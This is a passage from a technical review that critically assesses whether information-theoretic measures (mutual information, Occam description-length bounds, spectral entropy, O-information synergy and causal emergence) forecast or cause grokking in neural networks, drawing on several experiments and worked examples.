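*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explained that the estimators could disagree so much because the true value of I(X;T) is uninformative here. In an ordinary trained network, the same input always produces the same activations. If the activation function never maps two different numbers to the same output, as with tanh, different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. The activations therefore identify the input completely, even if they differ only slightly between inputs. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, I(X;T) is 12 bits in every layer and at every training step, and for continuous inputs it is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins finer, the curves for the original network flattened towards the constant 12 bits.

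The falling curves of 2017 therefore can't have reflected a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues attribute them to *clustering*, in which inputs of the same class come to have such similar activations that they fall into the same bin. To study clustering with a well-defined quantity, the researchers added a little random noise to every hidden neuron, so that nearly equal activations really were hard to tell apart. The noise hardly changed the networks' accuracy on handwritten digits.

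Their simplest example has one neuron and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The input 3 belongs to one class and the other three belong to another. As training increases the weight, the four outputs first move apart, then the three from the same class merge at the lower end of tanh's range. If noise never causes one cluster to be mistaken for another, the mutual information is 2 bits for four clusters, 1.5 bits after two of them merge, and 0.81 bits after the third joins them. The measured mutual information rises and then dips twice, once for each merger.

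Clustering didn't track generalisation any better than the earlier estimates had. In a noisy version of the original tanh network, the test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200 while two of the layers were compressing. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevents most neurons from saturating. Compression almost disappeared, the test loss no longer rose, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. One extra percentage point is weak evidence that less compression is better, but the experiment shows that a network can generalise well with almost no compression.

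Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem by training networks whose activations could take at most 256 values per neuron, which made the mutual information meaningful and let them compute it exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Following a review by Geiger, they also list six earlier studies that observed compression, six that did not, and nine with mixed results. So binning did not create the original finding, but compression cannot be expected in every network.

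More recent work has separated kinds of compression that the original dispute did not distinguish. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a ten-number bottleneck on top of a fixed random recurrent network of 500 units to predict the next step of chaotic systems such as the Lorenz attractor. They did not retest the tanh experiments. One of their measures compares how well the learned representation predicts its own future with how well the individual units predict it. It fell for about ten epochs and then rose, completing half of its rise by about epoch 40. The other measures how independent the representation has become of the network's fixed settings, such as its input scaling. It rose from the start and completed half of its change by about epoch 8.

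Rajpal and Goodman also trained networks on scrambled targets, which removed the temporal structure of the task. The early changes in both measures still occurred, but most of the later gains did not. A detector based on the early changes would therefore have given false positives for networks with nothing useful to learn. They studied one small architecture, and neither measure is the binned mutual information of 2017 or a spectral entropy.

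Even where clustering accompanies generalisation, spectral entropy need not fall. Suppose a network that adds modulo 97 gathers its inputs into 97 tight clusters, one for each answer. The clusters carry log₂ 97, or 6.6 bits, however they are arranged. If they lie evenly around a circle, the effective rank is 2. If they are all equally far from one another, it is 96. The two arrangements are equivalent under the bottleneck theory, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation.

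### Short descriptions

Description-length theory starts from the network's weights instead of its activations. Its central result is the *Occam bound*, named after Occam's razor. Before looking at any data, choose a code that assigns a string of bits to every possible network, in such a way that no string is the beginning of another. Train a network on n examples drawn at random, and let L be the length of its string. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

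test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where test error is the expected share of wrong answers on new examples from the same source. The proof is short:

1. For one network chosen in advance, the training error is just an average over random examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than ε to e^(−2nε²).
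2. Training chooses among a vast number of networks, and one of them could do well on the training examples by luck. Allow each network a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L), so that every extra bit of description halves the allowance.
3. Because no string begins another, the values of 2^(−L) add up to at most 1. The probability that any network at all fails is therefore at most δ.
4. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound.

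Take n = 1,881, a fifth of the addition table modulo 97, and δ = 0.05:

| Length of description, L | Largest gap between test and training error |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.14 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.43 |
| about 5,400 bits | 1.00 |
| 12,414 bits | 1.51 |

The last row is for a description that simply lists the 1,881 training answers at 6.6 bits each. A network that contains such a list has no training error, but its test error could be anything, because the bound is at least 1 and an error rate can't exceed 1. A network that has found the rule for addition could have a far shorter description. The bound guarantees a small gap when the description is short, but a long description doesn't prove that the network will generalise badly.

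The bound also doesn't explain why the short description should arrive late in training. Miller and colleagues suggest a reason. They assume that the simplest solutions generalise best on algorithmic datasets. If complex solutions with low training error are easy to reach from typical starting weights and simple ones are not, training finds a memorising network first. A pressure towards simplicity can then slowly move it to a simple solution. They don't claim that this is the only route to grokking.

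### Compressing a network as it groks

The length of the shortest program that prints a string is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. No procedure can compute it in general, but any compressed file gives an upper limit. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, used this to follow the complexity of the weights through training. Running the standard compression program bzip2 on the raw weights gave almost a flat line, because the weights are full of noise from their random starting values and from training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore removed as much noise as they could first:

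1. Approximate the weight matrices by ones of lower rank, keeping only the largest singular values, wherever that saves space.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. Reject the result if the training loss has changed by more than a tolerance ε.
4. Compress what is left with bzip2 and record the file size.
5. Repeat with other ranks and step sizes, and keep the smallest file.

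In the main experiments the tolerance ε was 1, which is fairly generous. When the loss rises from near 0 to 1, the typical probability of the correct answer drops from near 1 to 0.37. Complexity followed a similar course at other tolerances.

The experiments used transformers with one or two layers, trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six seeds per setting. Complexity rose while the networks memorised their training equations, then fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation stayed at high complexity and never generalised. The regularised networks in the main comparison were trained with weight decay, noise in the weights and a penalty on the entropy of the weight matrices.

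This fits the description-length account, but it is limited evidence for a warning signal. DeMoss and colleagues describe the fall as accompanying generalisation and report no lead time. Their comparison also can't separate the effect of generalisation from that of regularisation, because every regularised network generalised and the unregularised ones did not. Weight decay and the entropy penalty push towards compressible weights whether or not the network has learned the rule. A regularised network that never generalises would be a more informative control.

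The pattern also depends on a good compressor. With rounding alone, the estimates were about twice as large, and the rise and fall no longer appeared in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction.

DeMoss and colleagues used a version of the Occam bound with an extra term, 2 log K, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity. Every bound they obtained was *vacuous*, meaning too large to rule out any error rate. A rough calculation with the simpler formula shows how far they were from a useful guarantee. Their one-layer transformer has about 200,000 weights, or 6.4 million bits at 32 bits each. With 20% of the table used for training, the description would have to be shorter than about 7,400 bits to give a gap below 1. Even a fortyfold reduction, the most by which they say their method improves on naive compression, would leave 160,000 bits. They found a correlation between falling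 complexity and generalisation, in a direction the theory makes plausible, but the theory does not yet guarantee anything about these networks.

### From weights to activations

The Occam bound depends on how briefly the weights can be described, but most claimed warning signals are based on the entropy of activations, and low entropy doesn't imply a short description. Suppose a network memorises random yes-or-no labels for 1,881 inputs. Its last layer can send every "yes" to one point and every "no" to another. All the variance then lies along one line, so the spectral entropy is zero. Yet the weights must contain 1,881 random bits, which no code can reliably shorten. With L = 1,881, the bound permits a gap of 0.59, which is worse than the error rate of 0.5 from guessing.

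The reverse implication also fails, because a network can be simple and generalise perfectly while its spectral entropy is close to the maximum. For example, a layer with 97 neurons can answer sums modulo 97 by switching on only the neuron numbered a + b, wrapped round at 97. This rule takes one line to state, and a network that follows it is right on every equation. Over the whole table, the layer's activations have an effective rank of 96, the most that 97 points can have after centring.

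Mutual information has a similar gap, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged. Shuffling the input patterns leaves the mutual information unchanged, so it can't distinguish a simple rule from a random assignment of answers. They proposed fixing this by adding noise to the rule, so that the answer becomes less certain near the boundary between classes. Saxe and colleagues objected that adding noise to the representation introduces another arbitrary choice. They described linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but have different mutual information with the input once noise is added.

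Low-rank weights can both shorten a network's description and limit its activations to fewer directions. When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of rank r, the products span at most r directions. Such a matrix also takes less space to store. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but at rank 10 it needs only 10 × (128 + 512) = 6,400 numbers. The link is only partial because transformers add each layer's output back to its input, which can restore the missing directions. Full-rank weights can also produce activations that vary in few directions if their inputs do.

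Weight decay could also make the two quantities fall together without either one causing generalisation. Gu and colleagues found that the average distance between a network's codes for neighbouring numbers closely follows the test loss, and they attribute the even arrangement of these codes to weight decay. Full test accuracy also requires every test equation to lie close enough to equations in the training set, which weight decay can't ensure. If activation entropy falls for the same reason as the distance between codes, it would indicate only how far regularisation has progressed.

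## Synergy and redundancy among neurons

The spectral entropy of a layer depends only on its covariance matrix, which describes only pairs of neurons, so it can miss structure that exists only in larger groups. If three neurons follow the XOR rule, any two of them determine the third, but no two are correlated, so their covariance matrix is the same as that of three independent neurons. Synergy measures this joint information. If a network gains an ability by combining features that are useless on their own, its synergy might rise before the ability appears.

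### Synergy in a network that groks

In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, a 2024 ICML workshop paper, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo applied these measures to grokking. They wanted a progress measure that, unlike the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues, doesn't require knowing the network's algorithm in advance. Their network, with one hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons, learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the addition table. They trained five networks with different seeds in each setting.

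They used the O-information, which is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. With 250 neurons there are far too many subsets to check, so they simplified the layer first:

1. Record the activations of all 250 neurons over the input equations.
2. Sort the neurons into 10 groups with similar activity, and treat each group as one variable.
3. Reshape each variable to follow a bell curve while keeping the order of its values (a *Gaussian copula* transformation). The entropies then follow from a simple formula.
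4. Compute the O-information of every subset of two to ten groups, 1,013 subsets in all.
5. Take the lowest value, with its sign reversed, as the network's synergy and the highest value as its redundancy. For the plots, rescale both to run from 0 to 1.

The two scores usually come from different subsets, so both can rise at once. With a weight decay of 0.1, Clauw and colleagues divided training into five phases:

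| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | low | high | no generalisation yet |
| Emergence | rises | falls | test loss peaks |
| Divergence | falls | falls | small peak in test loss |
| Delayed emergence | rises quickly | rises quickly | generalisation still to come |
| Decoupling | falls | rises | test accuracy rises |

They interpret the first rise in synergy as features combining but failing to form a general solution at this low weight decay, and the second rise as features combining successfully. They suggest that the network drops unneeded combinations in the last phase. With a weight decay of 2, synergy had a single, larger peak, and decoupling followed with no divergence in between. The network also generalised sooner after fitting the training equations.

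To check that weight decay alone wasn't responsible, they removed it and instead multiplied the initial weights by α = 8, keeping the overall size of the weights constant during training. These networks also went straight to an emergence phase, but the order of events was different. Redundancy dropped quickly at first, and synergy rose only after a delay.

The estimator limits what these curves can show. Clauw and colleagues argue that pairwise measures cannot capture the interactions behind grokking, but after step 3 every entropy depends only on correlations between pairs of groups. The method can detect some synergy, for example when one group's activity follows the sum of two other groups' independent activities. But for three variables that follow the XOR rule, it would give an O-information of 0 instead of −1 bit. The grouping also hides redundancy, because neurons that duplicate one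 another tend to fall into the same group. The O-information is calculated from the neurons' activity without the correct answers, so synergy can rise without involving anything relevant to addition.

### The early peak as a forecast

Clauw and colleagues claim that a small peak in synergy early in training can predict whether a network will grok. They compared seven settings:

| Setting | Grokked? | Synergy |
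|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 | yes | early peak |
| Weight decay 2 | yes | early peak |
| Weight decay 10 | no | lower |
| Weight decay 50 | no | lower |
| Initial weights × 8, no weight decay | yes | peak |
| Initial weights × 1 | no | drops and does not recover |
| Initial weights × 50 | no | drops and does not recover |

(The text of the paper gives the last multiplier as 5, but the plot gives it as 50.)

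The 35 runs cover only seven configurations, with five seeds each. Clauw and colleagues found the peak in the same runs whose outcomes it is supposed to predict. They didn't set a threshold for what counts as a peak and then test it on new runs, and they don't report false alarms or lead times. They say the idea needs more models and statistical tests.

The failed runs are also easy cases. In the usual implementation of AdamW, the optimiser they used, weight decay multiplies every weight at each step by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay setting. At their learning rate of 0.03, a setting of 2 removes 6% of each weight per step, and a setting of 10 removes 30%. At 50 the multiplier is −0.5, which reverses the sign of every weight at every step before the gradient has any effect. Such networks may be unable to fit even their training equations. If so, the failure would be visible in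 the training loss, without any measure of synergy. A harder and more useful test would compare networks that all memorise their training set but differ in whether they later generalise.

A signal that changes before grokking is also only weakly supported as a predictor by that timing. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) makes this point about another proposed precursor. In all 179 of its runs that grokked, the network memorised the training set first, so anything that changes during memorisation will also come before grokking.

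Clauw and colleagues also tried to show that synergy contributes to generalisation. They set all neurons outside the most synergistic subset to zero and trained the reduced network. With a weight decay of 2, it grokked in fewer epochs than the full network, and with the larger initial weights it took about as long. But in these settings, the other neurons performed similarly when trained without the synergistic ones. If almost any part of the layer can learn the task, the experiment is weak evidence that synergy helps.

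A later study co-authored by Stramaglia, *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite sign. The researchers trained tensor networks, a kind of model borrowed from quantum physics, to sort inputs into three classes. They measured the O-information of the three output scores rather than that of hidden neurons. On small images of clothing, the O-information began strongly negative and jumped to positive values around the eighth or ninth pass through the network, when the model began to generalise. On satellite data, where the model overfitted, it stayed negative. They therefore associate redundancy with successful learning and synergy with disorder.

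A positive O-information can't be a general sign of success. A perfect classifier that gives 1 to the right class and 0 to the other two, with all three classes equally common, has an O-information of −0.42 bits. The clothing model, by contrast, had a test accuracy below 10% on one of its three classes. More importantly for a warning signal, Pomarico and colleagues saw a moderate peak one pass before the transition on both tasks, but on the satellite data it preceded a jump in training accuracy without comparable accuracy on new data.

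### Emergence defined as synergy

So far, synergy has been a candidate for a precursor. Riedl and Rosas propose making it part of the definition of emergence. On their account, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They describe three tests, of which the most practical is the score

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+ℓ}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+ℓ})

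- X_{1,t}, …, X_{n,t} are the states of the system's parts at time t, such as the positions of the birds in a flock.
- V_t is a *macro signal* computed from all the parts, such as the centre of the flock.
- ℓ is how far ahead to predict.
- The first term is how much the macro signal's present value reveals about its future value.
- Each term in the sum is how much one part, taken alone, reveals about that same future value.

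A positive Ψ means that the macro signal predicts its own future better than the parts do, even when the parts' separate contributions are added together. Here, this is called *causal emergence*. The word "causal" is misleading, because Ψ is calculated from observed behaviour without any intervention.

A negative Ψ doesn't rule out synergy, because the sum counts redundant information once for every part that carries it. Suppose the macro signal consists of two bits, each set to 0 or 1 with equal probability and then held fixed. The first bit is the XOR of two parts, which take new random values at each step but always keep the same XOR. The second bit is copied in each of m other parts. The macro signal predicts its own future perfectly, so the first term is 2 bits. Neither XOR part alone reveals anything about that future, while each copy reveals 1 bit.

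| Copies of the second bit | First term | Sum over parts | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | −8 |

The XOR bit is just as synergistic in the last row as in the first. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, many of them similar, Ψ will usually be negative whatever the network has learned. A rise in Ψ during training could come from either more synergy or less redundancy.

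Defining emergence by synergy has advantages over defining it by a jump on a benchmark. Synergy can be measured in one network at one checkpoint, while Wei and colleagues' definition requires comparing models of different sizes. Measuring synergy also requires researchers to specify which parts are supposed to add up to less than the whole. Riedl and Rosas add that their notion of emergence doesn't depend on how performance is scored, which would settle the dispute over metrics.

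That last advantage disappears if the score itself is the outcome. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each independently right half the time, and treat the correctness of each token as a part. All-or-nothing marking makes the outcome an AND gate, for which Riedl and Rosas calculate 0.31 bits of synergy using one measure. If the marker counts correct tokens instead, the same method gives 1 bit. Changing the marking scheme more than triples the synergy, which is positive under both schemes even though the tokens don't influence each other.

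Disagreement about redundancy causes a similar problem in another of their tests, *emergence capacity*, which checks for synergistic information in pairs of parts about their own joint future. Two coins lying untouched on a table pass this test under minimum mutual information, which assigns 1 bit of synergy to a pair of independent bits, but fail under a definition that assigns no redundancy to independent sources. Ψ is also 0 for the coins if the macro signal is the pair of states. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking results with a second definition that could give a different result.

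The full decomposition is also infeasible to compute for any realistic network, since with only six sources it already has about 7.8 million parts. Even pairs or small subsets need a lot of data, because small samples inflate the estimates of mutual information and therefore the apparent synergy.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each attention head's output while a language model wrote 100 tokens, then calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. In trained models, synergy was concentrated in the middle layers. In Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, this pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually. The researchers ranked the heads within each checkpoint, so their curves show where synergy is concentrated but not whether the total rose.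 They also didn't compare when the pattern formed with when the model gained any particular ability.

### A prediction about grokking

Riedl and Rosas apply their framework to grokking. They reason that redundant information is easy to learn because any one neuron that picks it up reduces the loss. Synergistic information reduces the loss by almost nothing until several neurons are coordinated, so the network should memorise first using redundant representations and find the synergistic ones later. They predict that the O-information of the hidden layer will switch from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy. A smooth drift that follows training accuracy would be evidence against this prediction. They also expect a penalty on synergy to delay generalisation without preventing memorisation.

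Riedl and Rosas cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support for their prediction. The early shift from redundancy to synergy fits, but the timing at the jump doesn't, because synergy falls and redundancy rises in the decoupling phase, when test accuracy rises. The comparison isn't exact, since Clauw and colleagues reported the most extreme subsets and not the O-information of the whole layer. Still, the evidence so far suggests that synergy builds up before generalisation and declines during it, which is not the switch that Riedl and Rosas predict.

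### Causal emergence during training

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tracked Ψ through training, using the same design as in their later *Invariance before structure*. To compute Ψ, they took the 500 units of the fixed random network as the parts and the trained bottleneck's activity along its three main directions of variance as the macro signal. The network learned to predict the next step of three dynamical systems, each presented in many random rotations. They tested it on new rotations and on three systems it had never seen. Without the bottleneck, the network fitted its training data but failed both tests.

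Ψ fell early in training, reached a minimum and then rose. Rajpal and Goodman identify the fall with memorisation and the rise with generalisation, and they compare the turning point to grokking. But the prediction error fell steadily throughout, with no plateau or sudden improvement. Ψ therefore began to rise after performance had started to improve, and performance did not jump later. Ψ did turn before the information bottleneck loss, but that is another internal measure, not a measure of performance.

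After training, Ψ was more informative. Networks whose bottleneck predicted its own future well had lower prediction error. Among networks whose bottlenecks did this equally well, error was lower when individual units predicted the bottleneck's future poorly. These are correlations across trained networks, and Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether causal emergence is necessary for generalisation. Ψ also can't be compared across tasks, because harder tasks produced both higher Ψ and larger errors.

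A similar dip and rise appeared in recordings from eight rats learning a maze over eight sessions. A network was trained to read the rats' position and speed from their neurons, and the estimated minimum of Ψ came before that of the network's error. This error doesn't measure how well the rats had learned the maze.

In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman added a correction to Ψ for redundancy between pairs of units. Even with this correction, Ψ for 500 units stayed negative throughout training. The error again fell steadily on the training systems, new rotations and unseen systems. The runs with scrambled targets showed that only the later recovery of Ψ depended on learning the task.

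The paper's other measure, of independence from the fixed network's settings, is

Λ = 1 − (information about the settings in the learned representation) / (information about the settings in the raw activity)

Λ is 0 if the representation contains as much information about the settings as the raw activity does, and 1 if it contains no detectable information about them. It rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 on the training systems. With scrambled targets it still reached about 0.85, so nearly 40% of the rise occurred even when there was nothing useful to learn. Λ began rising at the start of training, when performance also began to improve, so it gave no advance warning.

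Λ would also be impractical as a monitor. Each estimate came from 400 networks, covering 100 settings with four starting points each. A developer monitoring one expensive training run can't repeat it 400 times. The calculation also requires the true state of the system the network is learning to predict, which is available for the Lorenz equations but not for most tasks.

*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) examined agents trained by reinforcement learning, where the network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Causal emergence predicted the agents' final reward better than entropy, mutual information or effective dimension did. It followed the reward closely over a whole run, but its short-term changes were almost unrelated to short-term changes in reward. A measure like this might help identify which runs will end well, but it would predict poorly when an ability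 will appear.

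## Experiments that change the entropy

Entropy could fall before a network generalises without causing it to generalise, for example if weight decay produces both effects. Lowering the entropy by some other means would then not help the network generalise. The fall in entropy could still be a useful signal, but only while the link between the two effects holds. A developer who changed the weight decay or the optimiser might lose the signal without noticing. If low entropy is itself a step towards generalising, the link is more likely to hold after such changes.

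Researchers can change the entropy during training and check whether this changes when grokking occurs. Keeping entropy high tests whether grokking requires a collapse in entropy, and forcing it down tests whether a collapse is enough to cause grokking. Both tests need a control that disturbs training equally without changing the entropy.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a fuller design to test a different precursor, which concerns the geometry of the loss. After a baseline run, the network trains again from the same initial weights under four other conditions: a single push that amplifies the signal, repeated noise, removal of one component of the gradient, and a milder penalty on that component. In an earlier experiment of this kind, suppressing the component prevented grokking, while boosting the curvature had no effect, as would be expected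 of something necessary but not sufficient. The experiments on entropy have fewer conditions and are harder to interpret.

### Blending representations

Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as an Empirical Signature of Delayed Generalisation in Grokking*, tried to keep the entropy high. The paper is a later version of the one by Truong and colleagues (Khanh and Hoa are the given names of its first two authors, whose family name is Truong). In ten baseline runs on addition modulo 97, a one-layer transformer reached 99% test accuracy after 14,360 steps on average, and its entropy began to drop quickly about 1,020 steps earlier.

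The intervention changes how the training program computes the loss:

1. Take the last representation z_i of each example in the batch.
2. Blend it with the representation of the next example in the batch: 0.9 z_i + 0.1 z_(i+1).
3. Compute the loss for example i twice, once from z_i and once from the blend, with the same correct answer both times.
4. Train on the average of the two losses.

All ten networks still grokked, but an average of 5,020 steps later (the averages in the paper's table imply 5,060). The one-sided p-value was 0.044, so if blending made no difference, a delay at least this large would occur by chance in about 4% of such experiments. A two-sided test, which also counts speedups, would give about 0.09. Khanh and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than definitive.

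They also considered whether blending might delay grokking by changing the size of the weights, which Liu and colleagues had linked to grokking. A second experiment combined blending with rescaling the weights, so that their overall size followed the same course as in the baseline. Of 30 networks, 28 grokked within the limit of 50,000 steps, on average 8,304 steps later than the baseline. This result is statistically much stronger (p = 0.00005) and makes it unlikely that blending works only by changing the size of the weights.

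But the delay also grew, from 5,020 steps to 8,304. If the size of the weights didn't matter, holding it fixed should have left the delay roughly unchanged. The difference could be chance, or the rescaling could slow grokking on its own. Runs with rescaling but no blending would have separated these explanations, but the experiment didn't include any.

### What else the blending changes

A simpler explanation is that blending makes the task harder. Suppose the network gives the right answer a score of 10 and each of the 96 wrong answers a score of 0, before converting the scores to probabilities. Blending lowers the right answer's score to 9 and raises the neighbour's answer to 1. This increases the blended half of the loss from 0.004 to 0.012 and changes the gradients, even though the network has learned the example just as well. Many disturbances of this kind might delay grokking, regardless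 of their effect on the entropy.

It's also unclear whether blending affects the entropy other than through its effect on learning. If the examples come in random order, neighbours in a batch are almost uncorrelated. The covariance matrix of the blended representations is then about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times the original one. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, which leaves the spectral entropy unchanged. The paper's lemma titled "Entropy Increase under Mixing" only limits how far blending can lower the entropy, and doesn't show that blending raises it.

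The entropy fell more slowly in the blended runs. This is weak evidence that entropy plays a causal role, because entropy in these networks normally falls as generalisation approaches, so anything that slows learning would probably delay both.

The missing control is a disturbance that harms learning as much as blending does but doesn't change how the entropy evolves from the baseline. Adding noise to the output scores might work, if the researchers could tune it to raise the training loss by the same amount without affecting the entropy. If grokking came just as late under this control, the entropy would not be needed to explain the delay, but little or no delay would make the case for entropy much stronger.

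Khanh and colleagues concede much of this, listing altered gradients, changes in the optimiser's running averages and effects on attention as plausible alternative explanations that they have not ruled out. In the later version of the paper, they also call the evidence "interventional" instead of "causal", the word used in earlier versions. But they still conclude that the entropy collapse, not the growth of the weights, is the "proximate driver" of the delay, a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

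### Penalising extra dimensions

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, pushed in the opposite direction. His preprint uses *effective dimensionality*, which he calculates from the eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_d of the covariance matrix:

D = (Σ μ_j)² / Σ μ_j²

Like effective rank, D is a rough count of the directions in use, but it gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues. For variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, D is 1.92 and the effective rank is 2.56.

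To lower the dimensionality, Kazanskii added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ Σ_layers Σ_(j > d*) μ_j

With the eigenvalues in descending order, the penalty adds up the variance in all directions after the first d*, the target dimensionality. He switched it on only after an initial period without it, usually 2,000 steps for multilayer perceptrons and 1,000 for transformers, and raised λ gradually to its full value. (A *multilayer perceptron* is a network of plain layers without the attention mechanism of a transformer.)

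Kazanskii trained the networks on addition and division modulo 97 and on the composition of permutations of five objects, using 30% of each operation's table for training. Most settings had five or ten seeds. The results table gives the average number of steps to grokking. Networks that failed to grok were counted at the maximum length of the run, which was 500,000 steps for perceptrons and 200,000 for transformers.

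| Network and task | No penalty | Best setting with penalty | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 52 times |
| Perceptron, division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 39 times |
| Perceptron, permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 23 times |
| Transformer, addition | 66,400 | 33,000 | 2.0 times |
| Transformer, division | 89,400 | 48,700 | 1.8 times |
| Transformer, permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 | 1.5 times |

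The effect on perceptrons learning addition is far too large to be chance. For every target from 2 to 64 dimensions, they grokked after an average of 7,000 to 17,600 steps, with ten seeds per target. Perceptrons with 32 or 64 neurons per layer never grokked without the penalty, but all ten did with it. When Kazanskii delayed the penalty until step 16,000, grokking came at about step 25,500, still hundreds of thousands of steps before the baseline.

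The other results are less reliable, because the table reports the best of many settings. For perceptrons learning permutations, the sweeps over target dimensionality and starting time gave averages between 149,000 and 274,000 steps, much closer to the baseline than the 12,800 in the table. For transformers learning permutations, 11 of the 15 averages in the tuning experiments were slower than the average without a penalty.

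The same combination of settings, with the same five seeds, appears to occur in all three of those tuning experiments, with averages of 68,000, 48,900 and 93,600 steps. The 1.5-fold speed-up comes from the lowest average, and the highest would have been a slowdown. Of the transformer results, only the addition result looks reproducible.

Even there, the effect reversed in wider networks. Kazanskii kept the target at four dimensions and increased the transformer's width from 32 to 64 and 128. Without the penalty, all five networks grokked at each of these widths. With it, two of five grokked at width 64 and one of five at width 128. Forcing the representations into very few directions can therefore prevent generalisation instead of making it happen sooner.

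### Whether dimensionality explains the speed-up

If low dimensionality drives grokking, a lower target might be expected to bring it forward. For perceptrons learning addition, it didn't:

| Target dimensionality d* | Average step of grokking |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 17,600 |
| 8 | 15,200 |
| 16 | 7,000 |
| 32 | 8,000 |
| 48 | 14,500 |
| 64 | 7,000 |

A target of 64 worked as well as 16, even though it leaves half of the layer's 128 directions free of the penalty. The different targets produced different effective dimensionalities in the deepest layer, so the speed-up doesn't seem to depend closely on how far the dimensionality falls. Kazanskii hypothesises that the speed-up comes from removing surplus directions in which the network could store memorised answers.

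The penalty can also shrink without any change in dimensionality, because it depends on the amount of variance in each direction, not on each direction's share of the total. With eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and a target of 2, the penalty is the sum of the two smallest eigenvalues, 1 + 1 = 2. Halving every activation divides the eigenvalues by four, so the penalty falls to 0.5, but the effective dimensionality stays at 2.9 and the spectral entropy doesn't change. Some of the benefit could therefore come from smaller differences between activations, in which case the penalty would work much like weight decay.

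Stronger weight decay also speeds up these networks. Raising it from the baseline of 0.1 to 1, with no penalty on dimensionality, cut the average for addition from 362,100 steps to 27,200, a 13-fold improvement. The penalty cut it to about 7,000 steps, which is 52 times faster than the baseline but only about four times faster than well-tuned weight decay, and the weight-decay runs varied widely. A useful control would be a penalty that shrinks the variance in all directions by the same proportion, leaving its distribution unchanged.

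### Penalising the entropy of the weights

DeMoss and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 times the spectral entropy of the weight matrices, which avoids this problem. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant leaves its entropy unchanged, so the network can't reduce the penalty just by scaling down all its weights.

They write that their method "causes grokking", because networks trained with it generalised and those trained without any regularisation did not. But the method combines the entropy penalty with noise in the weights and a weight decay of 1, and networks trained with weight decay alone also grokked. The whole combination is therefore enough for grokking, but the entropy penalty isn't necessary. They didn't train any networks with the penalty alone, so its own contribution is unknown.

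The full combination did produce the networks with the lowest effective rank and the smallest compressed size. DeMoss and colleagues use this to argue that their method finds simpler solutions than weight decay, but they don't measure whether it finds them sooner. The result also concerns the entropy of the weights rather than the representations. Testing a similar scale-free penalty on the activations, at several fixed levels of weight decay, would address the question about representations more directly than either experiment.

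### Enough, or necessary?

A run with no intervention gives the clearest evidence that a collapse in entropy is not enough for grokking. Khanh and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron and a one-layer transformer on the same arithmetic task modulo 41. Both memorised their training examples within 500 steps, and the transformer grokked at about step 1,600. The perceptron's test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps, even though its normalised entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the level of about 0.61 at which the transformers had grokked on addition modulo 97.

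They also measured how well the main directions of the perceptron's activations matched the sines and cosines that solve modular addition. The highest correlation was 0.052. The network had concentrated its activity into a few directions, but apparently not useful ones, and entropy doesn't measure whether the directions are useful. An appendix to the paper recommends giving up on runs whose entropy stays high for 30,000 steps, and claims that this rule identified every failed perceptron. The rule would not have caught this one, because its entropy did not stay high.

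Khanh and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture and suggest that attention helps a network find the sines and cosines. But other perceptrons do learn modular addition, including those of Clauw and colleagues and most of Kazanskii's. In four of his baseline runs, the effective dimensionality of the last hidden layer fell to half its initial value at about step 19,100, and grokking followed at about step 283,400. A perceptron that has not generalised after 80,000 steps may therefore just need longer. This is only a possibility, because the two experiments differ in network design, amount of data and measure of collapse. Either way, the perceptron did not generalise when its representations collapsed.

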